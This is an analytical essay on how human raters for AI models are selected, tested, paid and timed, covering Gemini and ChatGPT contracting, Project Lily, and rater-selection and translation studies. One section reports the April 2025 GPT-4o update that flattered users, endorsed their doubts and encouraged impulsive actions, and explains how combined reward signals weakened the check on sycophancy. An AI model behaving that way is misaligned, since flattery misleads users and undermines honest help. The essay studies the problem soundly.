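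A test item can also measure taste. For example, the prompt might be "My dog died this morning and I have to give a presentation at two. Where do I start?" Answer A opens with two sentences of sympathy and suggests asking a colleague to postpone. Answer B goes straight to a plan for finishing the slides in an hour. Under the MENLO guidelines, a helpful tone needs both practical help and emotional engagement, so an answer key based on them would probably favour A. But some people would much rather have B. A candidate who prefers B would lose a mark without having made a mistake, and could gain it next time by remembering that sympathy comes first.

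Meta's published examples include a real case of this kind. A Danish user asks how to read tiny writing on their wrist during an exam. Raters gave a 2 to an answer that refused to help with cheating and offered study advice, and a 4 to one that gave tips on where to put the text. The example illustrates fairness of tone, which the guidelines partly define as not being preachy. Someone more concerned with discouraging cheating, such as a schoolteacher, might well have reversed the scores.

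Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of question. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, had three people judge each of 1,920 pieces of advice from language models on short stories. Alpha was 0.95 when raters were asked whether the advice consisted of praise, suggestions or both, which is clear from reading it. Alpha was 0.15 when a model had called a story perfect and raters were asked whether they agreed. The raters came from the same pool, so differences in how they were chosen or trained can't explain the gap.

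Candidates' reasons can help distinguish a difference of taste from a missed error. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, set a lower pass mark, a match of 0.7 with reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor in that subject read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the discrepancy was. Reading comments takes longer than counting matches, but the supervisor may also find that the candidate noticed something left out of the reference answer.

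### What a pass mark can show

A short test is a small sample of a person's judgement, so luck matters a lot. Suppose a candidate gets 70% of items right in the long run, and has to score at least 80% on a ten-item test. If the items are equally difficult and the candidate's mistakes are independent, the probability of getting exactly k right is the number of ways to choose k items out of ten, times 0.7^k, times 0.3^(10 − k). Adding up the three passing scores gives

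P(8 or more) = 45 × 0.7^8 × 0.3^2 + 10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 + 0.7^10 ≈ 0.38

So a candidate who falls well short of the standard still has a 38% chance of passing. If those who fail can take a new test of the same length, that candidate has a 62% chance of passing within two attempts, even if the retraining in between teaches them nothing. MENLO's retraining rule could have this effect if its practice tests were short.

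A longer test with a higher pass mark is much stricter. The table compares the ten-item test with one like Llama 2's third test, where candidates had to match at least 27 of 31 answers.

| Long-run share of matches with the key | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 | Chance of 27 or more out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 2% |
| 80% | 68% | 23% |
| 90% | 93% | 81% |

If half the applicants match the key 70% of the time and the other half 90%, about 29% of those who pass the short test will come from the weaker half. On the long test, that falls to about 3%. But the long test rejects about a fifth of the stronger applicants, which a developer can probably accept if plenty of people apply.

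Someone who matched Meta's key 73% of the time, as often as OpenAI's researchers had matched one another on summaries, would reach the third test's 87% pass mark only about once in 20 attempts. So either Meta's team had unusually uniform preferences or, more likely, the questions were more clear-cut than most real comparisons. Clear-cut questions make a fair test, but they can't measure how well a candidate judges two fluent answers when one contains a small mistake.

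A single pass mark can admit raters who catch no factual errors, even when the test score is very reliable. For example, a 31-question test with a pass mark of 27 might have four questions that depend on spotting a factual error and 27 that are matters of taste. A candidate who matches the developer's taste perfectly but misses every error would pass, while one who catches all four errors but disagrees on five matters of taste would score 26 and fail. Developers could avoid this by setting a separate pass mark for factual errors. Meta did something similar for grammar, where agreement on other questions could not make up for a low score.

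Passing a test also shows only that a rater can do the kind of work in the test. MENLO's raters took their practice tests on English examples and then graded answers in Marathi, Czech or Swahili. The tests could show that they understood the grading system, but not that they knew enough about local customs to notice a false claim about a Marathi festival. For that knowledge, Meta relied on the language checks, local recruitment and the experts, and the researchers didn't speak most of the languages well enough to check the experts.

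Evidence that entrance tests pick out more accurate raters is hard to find, though none of this shows that the tests are useless. OpenAI's comparison of screened and unscreened raters for InstructGPT didn't measure accuracy. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) comes closer by comparing contractors with professionals on tasks with known answers. The contractors did very slightly better at reading comprehension, and the paper concludes that rigorous selection and enough training can match professional expertise. The contractors had gone through both, so it is unclear which helped.

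## Contracted rating for Gemini and ChatGPT, 2023–2026

A rater who can spot a false statement on an entrance test still needs time to look for one at work, and a way to skip questions they know nothing about. Two recent jobs give an idea of how much of each raters get. In one, people rate answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. In the other, which OpenAI calls Project Lily, they grade ChatGPT's replies to real users. Most of what outsiders know about these jobs comes from leaked documents, workers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and a trade union trying to organise raters. The companies have added only short statements.

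### Who employs Gemini's raters

Google outsources this work. In 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, contractors at Appen and Accenture reviewed its answers at high speed for as little as $14 an hour, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

The best-documented supplier since then is GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by the Japanese group Hitachi. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reported on a case that the Alphabet Workers Union had brought before the US labour regulator. The union said about 1,800 people at GlobalLogic did rating, labelling and training work for Google's AI products. It accused the company of banning talk about wages on its internal forums and of firing Ricardo Levario, who led a team of "super-raters",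 for starting such talk. GlobalLogic made no immediate comment. Google replied that Hitachi employed these workers and was responsible for their working conditions.

The total number of people rating for Google is uncertain. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

The fullest account of the raters' working conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The two groups found respondents through social media and workers' own networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The sample also included people who rate search results or check videos.

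Some of GlobalLogic's raters work for it directly, and others work for one of at least seven staffing firms, such as Digitive and Cynet. A rater at Digitive has two companies, Digitive and GlobalLogic, between them and the Google researchers who want the rating. In 2020, after their trouble with the copying summariser, OpenAI's researchers had more direct contact with raters and answered their questions themselves.

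Only 15% of the respondents called their training highly effective, and 36% called it not effective. According to the summary, 87% regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never"; 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

An anonymous GlobalLogic worker in Texas described getting almost no training and having to be 97% accurate using documents that didn't cover the range of answers in the queue. If this single account is accurate, the target was even stricter than the 87% pass mark on Llama 2's third test, and raters could meet it regularly only if the checked items were very clear-cut or they had learned exactly what the checker wanted.

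Raters struggle to learn from mistakes that nobody explains. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and one complained of having work rejected without a reason. A former rater at Outlier, a Scale AI platform, knew the business world well but was marked down by a reviewer who didn't. There was an appeal process, but managers preferred to tell raters to raise their average by doing more good tasks. That would have improved the rater's score, but any mistake in the reviewer's marking would have stayed in the data.

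### Five minutes to check the facts

One Digitive rater on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checks facts all day and has five minutes for each task. Suppose a task consists of two answers of 400 words each. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading both once takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, leaving 100 seconds to check facts and record a rating. If each answer makes eight statements that could be wrong, the rater has at most about six seconds to check each one, barely enough to type a search.

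Time limits matter more when pay depends on them. A worker at Telus, a vendor that also supplies Google, said he was given an estimated time to judge whether a YouTube video broke the rules. If the estimate was five minutes and he took ten, he was paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate other Telus workers reported, someone who takes ten minutes to do a five-minute task carefully earns $7 an hour, slightly below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

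On some Outlier projects the penalty was harsher. If a rater exceeded a task's one-hour limit, the task expired and the rater earned nothing. A rater who noticed a doubtful date in the answer 55 minutes into such a task would earn full pay by leaving it alone, but might lose an hour's pay by looking it up.

About 110 of the 160 respondents had an average estimated time for their tasks, and more than half of them thought it was often too short for accurate work. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of Google rating projects told staff to cut their times or lose their jobs. Opinions like these can't establish how many errors raters miss, and experiments on time-limited raters are a better way to find out.

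Developers do need some time limit, because raters paid by the hour could otherwise work very slowly, and OpenAI required a minimum speed from its coached raters in 2020. But one time estimate has to cover very different tasks. A former Outlier worker described projects with an average of five minutes per task that sometimes included an essay-length text, which the rater had to read, grade and comment on.

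More than 60% of raters given estimated times said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. Skipping a task loses the work on it but keeps a rushed guess out of the data.

### Rating the parts you understand

In December 2024 Google reportedly gave GlobalLogic new guidance that raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report on the internal guidance, which TechCrunch had seen. Until then, raters had been told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in its subject, such as coding or mathematics. Now they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing,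 or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better.

Google replied that its raters give feedback on style, format and other matters as well as content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, since raters would judge only what they understood. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark for checking factual accuracy.

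Google's defence is reasonable as long as Google keeps the partial ratings separate from any overall verdict. Suppose someone asks Gemini whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. One answer has tidy headings and says this is fine. The other says in two plain sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with some of these tablets, can harm the kidneys, so the person should ask a pharmacist. A rater with no medical knowledge can judge the headings, but if asked which answer is better overall, they may have only the headings to judge by.

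Let 100 raters judge this pair, of whom 20 know some medicine and choose the right answer 85% of the time. The other 80 all choose the tidy one. The right answer then gets 17 votes out of 100, and a reward model that fits those votes would score it lower by

ln(0.17 / 0.83) = −1.59

Under the old rule the 80 would have skipped, and the right answer would have led by ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, no reward model learns this mistake directly, but a team comparing two versions of Gemini would conclude that the worse one was an improvement. The notes about missing expertise could prevent this if Google uses them to discount the 80 votes.

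FACTS Grounding is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it tests whether answers are accurate to the material supplied with the question, and someone who asks about ibuprofen usually doesn't supply any.

Expertise also goes to waste when specialists are assigned general work. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology, then given them the same work as people without advanced degrees.

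### Grading ChatGPT's answers in Project Lily

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT and grade possible replies. Cox saw instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system, and interviewed an anonymous source who works with the prompts. OpenAI confirmed that it filters personal information out of the conversations before people read them, and acknowledged that the filter can miss things.

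The rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The task may also include a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about that user, such as where they live. Before judging the answers, the rater writes one sentence describing what the user seems to want. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site that relayed Cox's findings, reports that there are four answers. The rater must note at least three points that fit or break the behaviour OpenAI expects, and scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

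Raters benefit from writing down what they think the user is asking before reading the response. A user who complains that their landlord came in while they were out might want to know whether that was legal, or how to word a letter about it. A rater who has already chosen between these readings is less likely to accept a fluent answer to the wrong question. OpenAI's raters did something similar in 2020, when they recorded how they understood a summary before seeing the original post.

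The scores also show when every answer is bad, which pairwise comparisons don't. If OpenAI turned scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1 into comparisons, it would get four preferences and two ties, the same as it would from scores of 7, 7, 6 and 6.

Asking for at least three observations could lead raters to report whatever is easiest to see. A rater can find three emojis, an empty compliment and a clumsy heading in half a minute, but may need ten minutes to confirm that one date is wrong.

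According to one of the guides, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. Much of the more specific advice is about what ChatGPT should avoid. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* lists excessive flattery, too many emojis and "AI-speak" as examples, and says OpenAI wants more restrained, professional language.

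ChatGPT also mustn't pose as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the model may say it found some information, but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or tell a user that it knows what something is like. Raters need no outside knowledge to enforce this rule, since a chatbot's claim to have been a chef is always false.

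According to Tom's Hardware, one reviewer described the work as very rote and said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. An instruction to be warm could, for example, conflict with one to be restrained when a user has just lost their job. The raters who agree most in such cases may simply have read the latest revision.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has a good reason to warn raters about flattery. In April 2025 it released a far too agreeable update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and had begun to withdraw the update by Monday.

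The update included a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

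Here is a made-up example of how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 lower than an honest one. Adding the thumbs signal raises the flattering reply's score by 0.3, and another change also raises it by 0.3. When the developer tests each change separately, the honest reply still wins by 0.2. But with both changes together, the flattering reply wins by 0.1, so testing them separately can miss the problem.

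OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, but its prepared evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when they are hard to quantify.

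The testers were experienced and knew the company's written standards for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. Their difficulty in naming the fault is a fair argument for pointing it out to raters, as the Project Lily guides do. But the episode isn't evidence that trained raters resist flattery better than users do, because OpenAI didn't say how much of its main reward signal came from trained raters.

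Flattery can also mean agreeing with something false. Suppose a user writes, "I've worked out why summer is hot. It's because we're closer to the Sun, right?" and the reply opens with "Brilliant thinking!" and agrees. A rater following a rule against flattery would probably mark down the compliment. But if the reply calmly confirmed the mistake without a compliment, the rater would need to know some astronomy, or remember that Australia has summer during the northern winter, to object.

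### How much of the guidance concerns truth

The reported parts of the Project Lily guides are enough for a rough answer. The table lists the qualities and rules that Cox, Tom's Hardware, International Business Times Australia and Punto Informatico describe, and shows whether a rater can apply each one without knowing the subject.

| Reported instruction | Mainly concerns | Can a rater apply it without knowing the subject? |
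|---|---|---|
| Understand what the user wants | Relevance | Yes |
| Give helpful, accurate assistance | Usefulness and truth | No |
| Write clearly, naturally and with suitable warmth | Manner | Yes |
| Don't flatter the user | Manner, and truth if the user is mistaken | Partly |
| Don't claim personal experience | Truth about the chatbot | Yes |
| Don't overuse emojis | Manner | Yes |
| Avoid "AI-speak" | Manner | Yes |
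| Don't be patronising | Manner | Yes |
| Use restrained, professional language | Manner | Yes |
| Take extra care with medical, legal or financial answers that lack sources | Sourcing | Partly |
| Flag obvious mistakes | Truth | Only for mistakes the rater recognises |

Five of the eleven instructions concern only manner, and only two directly address whether an answer's claims about the world are correct. This count doesn't show how much weight each instruction carries. Journalists may also have picked the more colourful instructions, such as one about a chatbot posing as a chef, because they are more entertaining to read about than checking sources.

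Tom's Hardware says that Project Lily raters do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team probably does. This would be a sensible division of labour, since raters can judge warmth and clarity without specialist knowledge, which leaves specialists free to check facts rather than style. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports the idea to some extent, since it lists correctness among several things the company considers when choosing reward signals.

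The division only works if the signal for correctness is strong enough. Suppose a Project Lily rater gives a 6 to a well-written answer with an error they didn't notice, and a 4 to a correct but stiff answer. If nothing offsets these scores in training, the answer with the error is favored by two points, even though the rater followed the guide. It would help if raters could say "I haven't checked this" separately from the score. Google reportedly does at least ask raters for a note of that kind.

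The available accounts of Gemini rating give less detail about the criteria. One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had learned to evaluate a language model's factual accuracy, tone, grammar, punctuation and relevance. Her employer then moved her to different tasks every day, which made little use of that skill. The Christian Science Monitor quoted a Dr Harbin, who had worked on Gemini through GlobalLogic, comparing the work to grading a high-school paper copied from the internet, which suggests that finding errors was a large part of her job.

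Pay doesn't follow the difficulty of the checking. A Project Lily worker in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour for work that mostly involves judging the manner of responses. Respondents to the union's survey, who included the Digitive fact-checker with five minutes per task, earned a median of $15 an hour. These figures come from different companies, and the first comes from a single worker, so they don't show how much anyone values accurate ratings. But extra pay would probably help most where checking takes longest.

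### Recruitment by AI interview

According to Punto Informatico, a recruitment agency called Crossing Hurdles sends Project Lily's contractors to Mercor, the vendor that pays them. Candidates for such work often start with an interview conducted by software. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a video interview in which an AI avatar assesses the technical depth of a candidate's answers and the candidate's pace, hesitations and enunciation. On Reddit, people with PhDs report failing the interview and not knowing why.

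Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its applicants worldwide. A low acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality, because a vendor could lower it by advertising more widely and attracting more applicants.

How much such a selective process helps depends on whether the interview measures anything related to catching errors. Assume that applicants' skill at catching errors and their interview scores both follow bell curves, and let r be the correlation between the two. If a vendor accepts the top 2% by interview score, their average skill exceeds that of all applicants by

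r × 2.42 standard deviations

Suppose applicants judge 70% of answers correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If r is 0.5, which would be very good for an interview, the accepted group averages about 80%. If r is 0.1, it averages about 72%, hardly better than a random group. How often a candidate says "um" could easily be almost uncorrelated with their ability to notice a wrong drug dose. A vendor could measure the correlation by giving accepted applicants and a sample of rejected ones the same test items, with answers that experts had established independently.

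In the union's survey, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for qualification tests, and 26% said they weren't paid for training. Among independent contractors, 56% said they weren't paid for training. One rater at WeLocalize, another vendor, thought the company only suggested training, rather than requiring it, so that it wouldn't have to pay for it. Applicants who need money soon may rush through or skip an unpaid course, whatever their ability.

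These arrangements are hard to follow because they involve so many companies. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites the Dutch research group SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. A developer may know how its own guide defines a good answer but not how a vendor's subcontractor chose or trained the rater using it.

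Even after candidates pass screening, the better-paid jobs can have the same time problems as the worse-paid ones. Bianet describes Victoria, a communications expert who uses a pseudonym because of her contract. She found the introduction to the work isolating and short of human guidance, but eventually settled into it. Then the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues received no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled in the same period. Victoria thought the client wanted enough people waiting that no task sat idle. The shorter limit presumably didn't change her skill as a rater, but it must have reduced the number of claims she had time to check.

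### Raters who let AI do the rating

Contractors can often also save time by asking a chatbot, but OpenAI's vendors forbid this. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) saw internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. All three had received instructions not to use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One document indicates that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

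The ban covers more than asking a chatbot which answer is better. Contractors who review other contractors' work must not use the writing tool Grammarly or AI translation in their feedback, and they must not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and suspiciously quick work. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they must not tell raters what raised their suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

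This is a reasonable way to catch cheats, but it has two weaknesses. Reviewers see mostly the written comments, so they have little evidence when a rater asks a chatbot to pick the better answer and then explains the choice in their own words. The main remaining sign is speed, and time limits encourage raters to work quickly anyway.

The other weakness is false accusations. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 raters use AI. If reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else, they will flag 40 cheats and about 48 honest raters. An honest rater who never learns what looked suspicious can't defend themselves or write differently next time. Reviewers who wait for several signs will accuse fewer honest raters but miss more cheats.

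Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's contractors, confirmed that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they felt no joy in the work and had needed a little boost.

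The developer has good reason to care whether raters use chatbots, since it is paying for human judgement. If a rater relays a chatbot's opinion, the developer may train its model to match the judgements of a chatbot with the same faults. But a careful rater might use a chatbot to find errors they would otherwise miss. A blanket ban prevents this too, though it is simpler to enforce than a rule that lets raters use AI to check a date but not to choose an answer.

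Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, though he doesn't link this person to OpenAI. The contractor disliked the work and sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer, or chose at random without paying attention. They doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating.

They are mostly right about a reward model that learns from everyone's choices. Suppose honest raters choose the better answer 75% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. If one rater in 300 always chooses the worse answer, the overall share falls only to 74.75%. If one in ten did so, it would fall to 67.5% and the gap to 0.73. But where only one person judges each comparison, as with most of the InstructGPT data, there are no other judgments to outweigh a saboteur's.

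Gold questions would quickly expose a rater who always chose the worst answer, but one who did so only occasionally would be much harder to catch. A rater who could get 90% of items right but deliberately got one in five wrong would average 72%, or about 14 out of 20 gold questions. A vendor would probably mistake this rater for an honest but mediocre one, and might send them for more training.

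## Choosing 12 summary raters out of 200

A stricter test at the start might keep careless raters out. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried this with summary raters in *A Needle in a Haystack* and published the numbers for every stage. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. The raters who passed agreed with one another far more than unselected raters did, but their judgements matched those of experts only weakly.

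### The test and the hour of work

Applicants had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%. These requirements are free to use, but they only show that earlier customers accepted the person's work, and customers may accept wrong answers if they can't recognize them.

The training part explained six qualities of a summary:

- understandability, or whether the summary makes enough sense to be worth rating;
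- compactness, which means that it doesn't repeat itself;
- grammaticality;
- coherence, or a clear and logical structure;
- faithfulness, which means that everything in it is in the article and reflects it accurately;
- saliency, or whether it keeps the most important information and leaves out the rest.

Applicants saw good and bad examples of each quality. When they tried an example themselves, they immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation. They then had to describe the task in two or three sentences of their own.

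In the test, applicants judged one summary of each of three articles, answering a yes-or-no question about each quality. The researchers marked these 18 judgements against their own ratings. In the third article, a highlighted instruction told applicants to ignore the task and select particular answers. Anyone who missed this attention check failed the whole test.

To advance, an applicant could make at most one mistake in 18 judgements, a stricter pass mark than those for Llama 2 and MENLO. If mistakes were independent, an applicant with a 90% chance of matching the researchers on each judgement would have only a 45% chance of passing. But only three of the judgements concerned faithfulness, and an applicant could accept a summary with an invented fact and still pass.

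Raters who passed moved on to an endurance task of ten batches. In each batch, they scored four summaries of an article, each by a different model, from 1 to 10 for saliency alone. The task took about an hour. Raters qualified by finishing it, and nobody marked their answers.

| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Took the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
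| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished it | 12 |

Eight of the 26 had perfect scores, and four of those finished the endurance task. The other 18 had made one mistake, and eight of them finished it. The whole process cost $514, or $42.80 per qualified rater, including Amazon's fees and pay for everyone who failed. The test paid $1 for about half an hour's work, which probably didn't encourage close reading.

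The endurance task showed who would keep going and gave the researchers enough data to compare raters. They needed at least eight batches from a rater to distinguish that person's agreement with the others from chance. They also recorded when each rater entered a score. One of the 12 usually submitted a batch in less time than most people would need to read the article. Removing that person raised alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, from 0.396 to 0.454. Researchers can use timing to catch a careless rater without knowing the right answers.

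### Better agreement than the researchers

To test whether the selected raters would also do well on another task, Zhang and colleagues asked them to compare one-sentence summaries with a reference summary. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how much of each summary's information also appeared in the other. All 12 accepted the work, and eight finished it within a week. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to 276 MTurk raters who hadn't taken part in the selection and to eight people from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted raters.

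| Group | Task | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test scores (4 people) | Saliency, 1–10 | 0.443 |
| One mistake on the test (8 people) | Saliency, 1–10 | 0.358 |
| Three researchers | Saliency, 1–10 | 0.201 |
| Selected raters (8 people) | Shared information, 1–5 | 0.534 |
| CloudResearch raters (8 people) | Shared information, 1–5 | 0.513 |
| Unselected raters (276 people) | Shared information, 1–5 | 0.080 |

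The three researchers worked on text generation but had no part in the study. Their low score probably doesn't mean that they understood summaries less well than the raters did. Saliency is partly a matter of opinion, and people who know a field may have more opinions about it.

The jump from 0.080 to 0.534 is large, but the two groups differed in more than selection. The selected raters were trained and each rated all 30 sets of summaries, while an unselected rater rated about two on average and had little time to get used to the scale. The CloudResearch raters did almost as well as the selected ones without taking the researchers' training or test, so the training may have added little.

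Discarding raters after they have done the ratings is also an easy way to produce agreement. The researchers filtered the unselected raters with a statistical method that estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of everyone's ratings. At its strictest setting, the filter raised alpha to 0.754, higher than for any group in the table, but it kept only 7.6% of the raters and left 12 of the 30 sets with no ratings.

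### Fifty questions against the experts

For the main result, Zhang and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from the comparison task and had experts answer them too. They took the median score of each group and calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two groups put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation with the experts was 0.03 for the selected raters, 0.08 for the CloudResearch raters and 0.10 for the raters who passed the statistical filter. GPT-4, given much the same instructions, reached 0.83.

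The researchers warn that the confidence intervals are too wide to draw conclusions about the human groups. For the selected raters, the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65. They conclude that their process doesn't guarantee correct ratings. They say the raters needed further training in correctness and that the endurance task might have to be accompanied by a correctness check, but they didn't try either remedy.

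The published correlation of 0.03 looks doubtful. Repeating the calculation on the median scores in the paper's appendix, which cover all 50 questions, gives about 0.33 for the selected raters and 0.84 for GPT-4, and the GPT-4 result is practically the published figure. The published confidence intervals are also about as wide as 10 questions would give. With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.33 would have an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55. So the selected raters' scores probably did correlate weakly with the experts'. They were within one point of the experts' scores on 39 of the 50 questions, compared with about 29 if the same scores were shuffled at random.

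Some of the selected raters' disagreements with the experts are hard to attribute to taste. In one pair, the reference summary described chief executives who avoid the press as rare, and the entire other summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The selected raters and the CloudResearch raters were asked whether everything in the second was also in the first, and both groups gave a median of 5, meaning almost all of it. The experts gave 1. Another pair differed only in whether two red panda cubs were born "on" or "in" the Isle of Man. The selected raters gave it a 2 for shared information, and the experts gave it a 5. Such an obvious mistake suggests that several raters misread the question or the scale.

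The experts weren't a perfect standard either, with an alpha of 0.52, about the same as the raters'. But GPT-4 could hardly have come so close to the experts' scores if they had been answering at random, so their judgements had something consistent in them that the selected raters mostly missed.

### How agreement and error come together

Suppose that a rater's score has three parts: what is true of the summaries, a habit that all the raters share, and that person's own slips. Let t, s and e be the shares of the variation in scores that come from each part, so that they add up to 1. Slips differ from person to person, so two raters agree only through the other two parts:

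agreement = t + s

Averaging the scores of n raters shrinks only the slips, so the correlation of their average with the truth is

√( t / (t + s + e/n) )

Agreement among the eight selected raters was 0.534. In a rough model, this is the share of the variance in their ratings that they had in common, and the remaining 0.466 is individual slips. If they had agreed only because they all saw the truth, their average would correlate with it at 0.95. The correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.33. Taking those ratings as the truth, this implies that truth accounts for about 0.06 of the variance and something else the raters shared for about 0.47, or nearly nine-tenths of what they had in common. Allowing for the experts' own disagreements would raise the share of truth somewhat, but it would still be well below half.

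Such a habit can come from a shared misreading of the instructions. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students and crowd raters and found that some of the mistakes were systematic misinterpretations of the guidelines. It concluded that parts of the guidelines had remained ambiguous. If most raters share a misreading, a filter based on agreement will remove the ones who read the guidelines correctly.

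The selection may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their raters on judging six qualities of a single summary, then asked them to compare the contents of two. The raters received instructions and examples for this new task, but no marks on their practice. The result is therefore weak evidence that training can't teach people to judge correctly, and better evidence that passing a test on one task is a poor predictor of performance on the next.

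### What professional translators saw

Researchers have more data on how much expertise matters in machine translation. In 2018, a group claimed that a translation system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned the claim, partly because it relied on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, a method that earlier studies had validated on much weaker systems.

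In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google tested the point with translations from a 2020 competition. They took ten translations of each of two sets of news articles, one translated from English into German and the other from Chinese into English. Three of the German translations and two of the English ones were by people, and the rest were by machines. Crowd raters scored each passage from 0 to 6, as did six professional translators for each language pair. All were native speakers of the language they were reading.

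A separate group of professionals instead highlighted individual errors, gave each one a category and rated it major, minor or neutral. A major error added five points and a minor one usually added one, so lower totals are better. These professionals received fairly short instructions because they already had experience with this kind of work.

The table shows five of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, with their rank among the ten in brackets.

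| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

The crowd raters gave almost everything a score of about 5 and ranked a machine first. Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest and nearly agreed on the order of the machines. The two groups had no members in common, so neither can have picked up this order from the other.

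The difference was much smaller for English into German, where the crowd raters' ranking correlated with the error points at 0.90, compared with 0.32 for Chinese. The crowd raters ranked the two ordinary human translations best, but they put the third human translation fifth, behind two machine translations. A linguist had produced it by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as possible, and the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd raters prefer literal translations because they are easy to check against the original.

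The professional translators beat the machines mostly by making fewer errors of meaning. For German, the machines received 3.3 times as many error points as the human translators for accuracy, and 2.1 times as many for fluency. For Chinese, 69% of the accuracy errors were major, but only 10.5% of the fluency errors. Ranking the translations by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by all errors. A reader who mainly notices whether the English sounds natural will therefore miss most of the differences between these translations.

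Professionals also differed in strictness. On the Chinese articles, the strictest counted 1.8 times as many error points as the most lenient. The researchers therefore had each rater score all ten versions of each article they were given, so that a strict rater was strict with every system. For projects that need reliable rankings, this would be better than dismissing whoever is furthest from the average.

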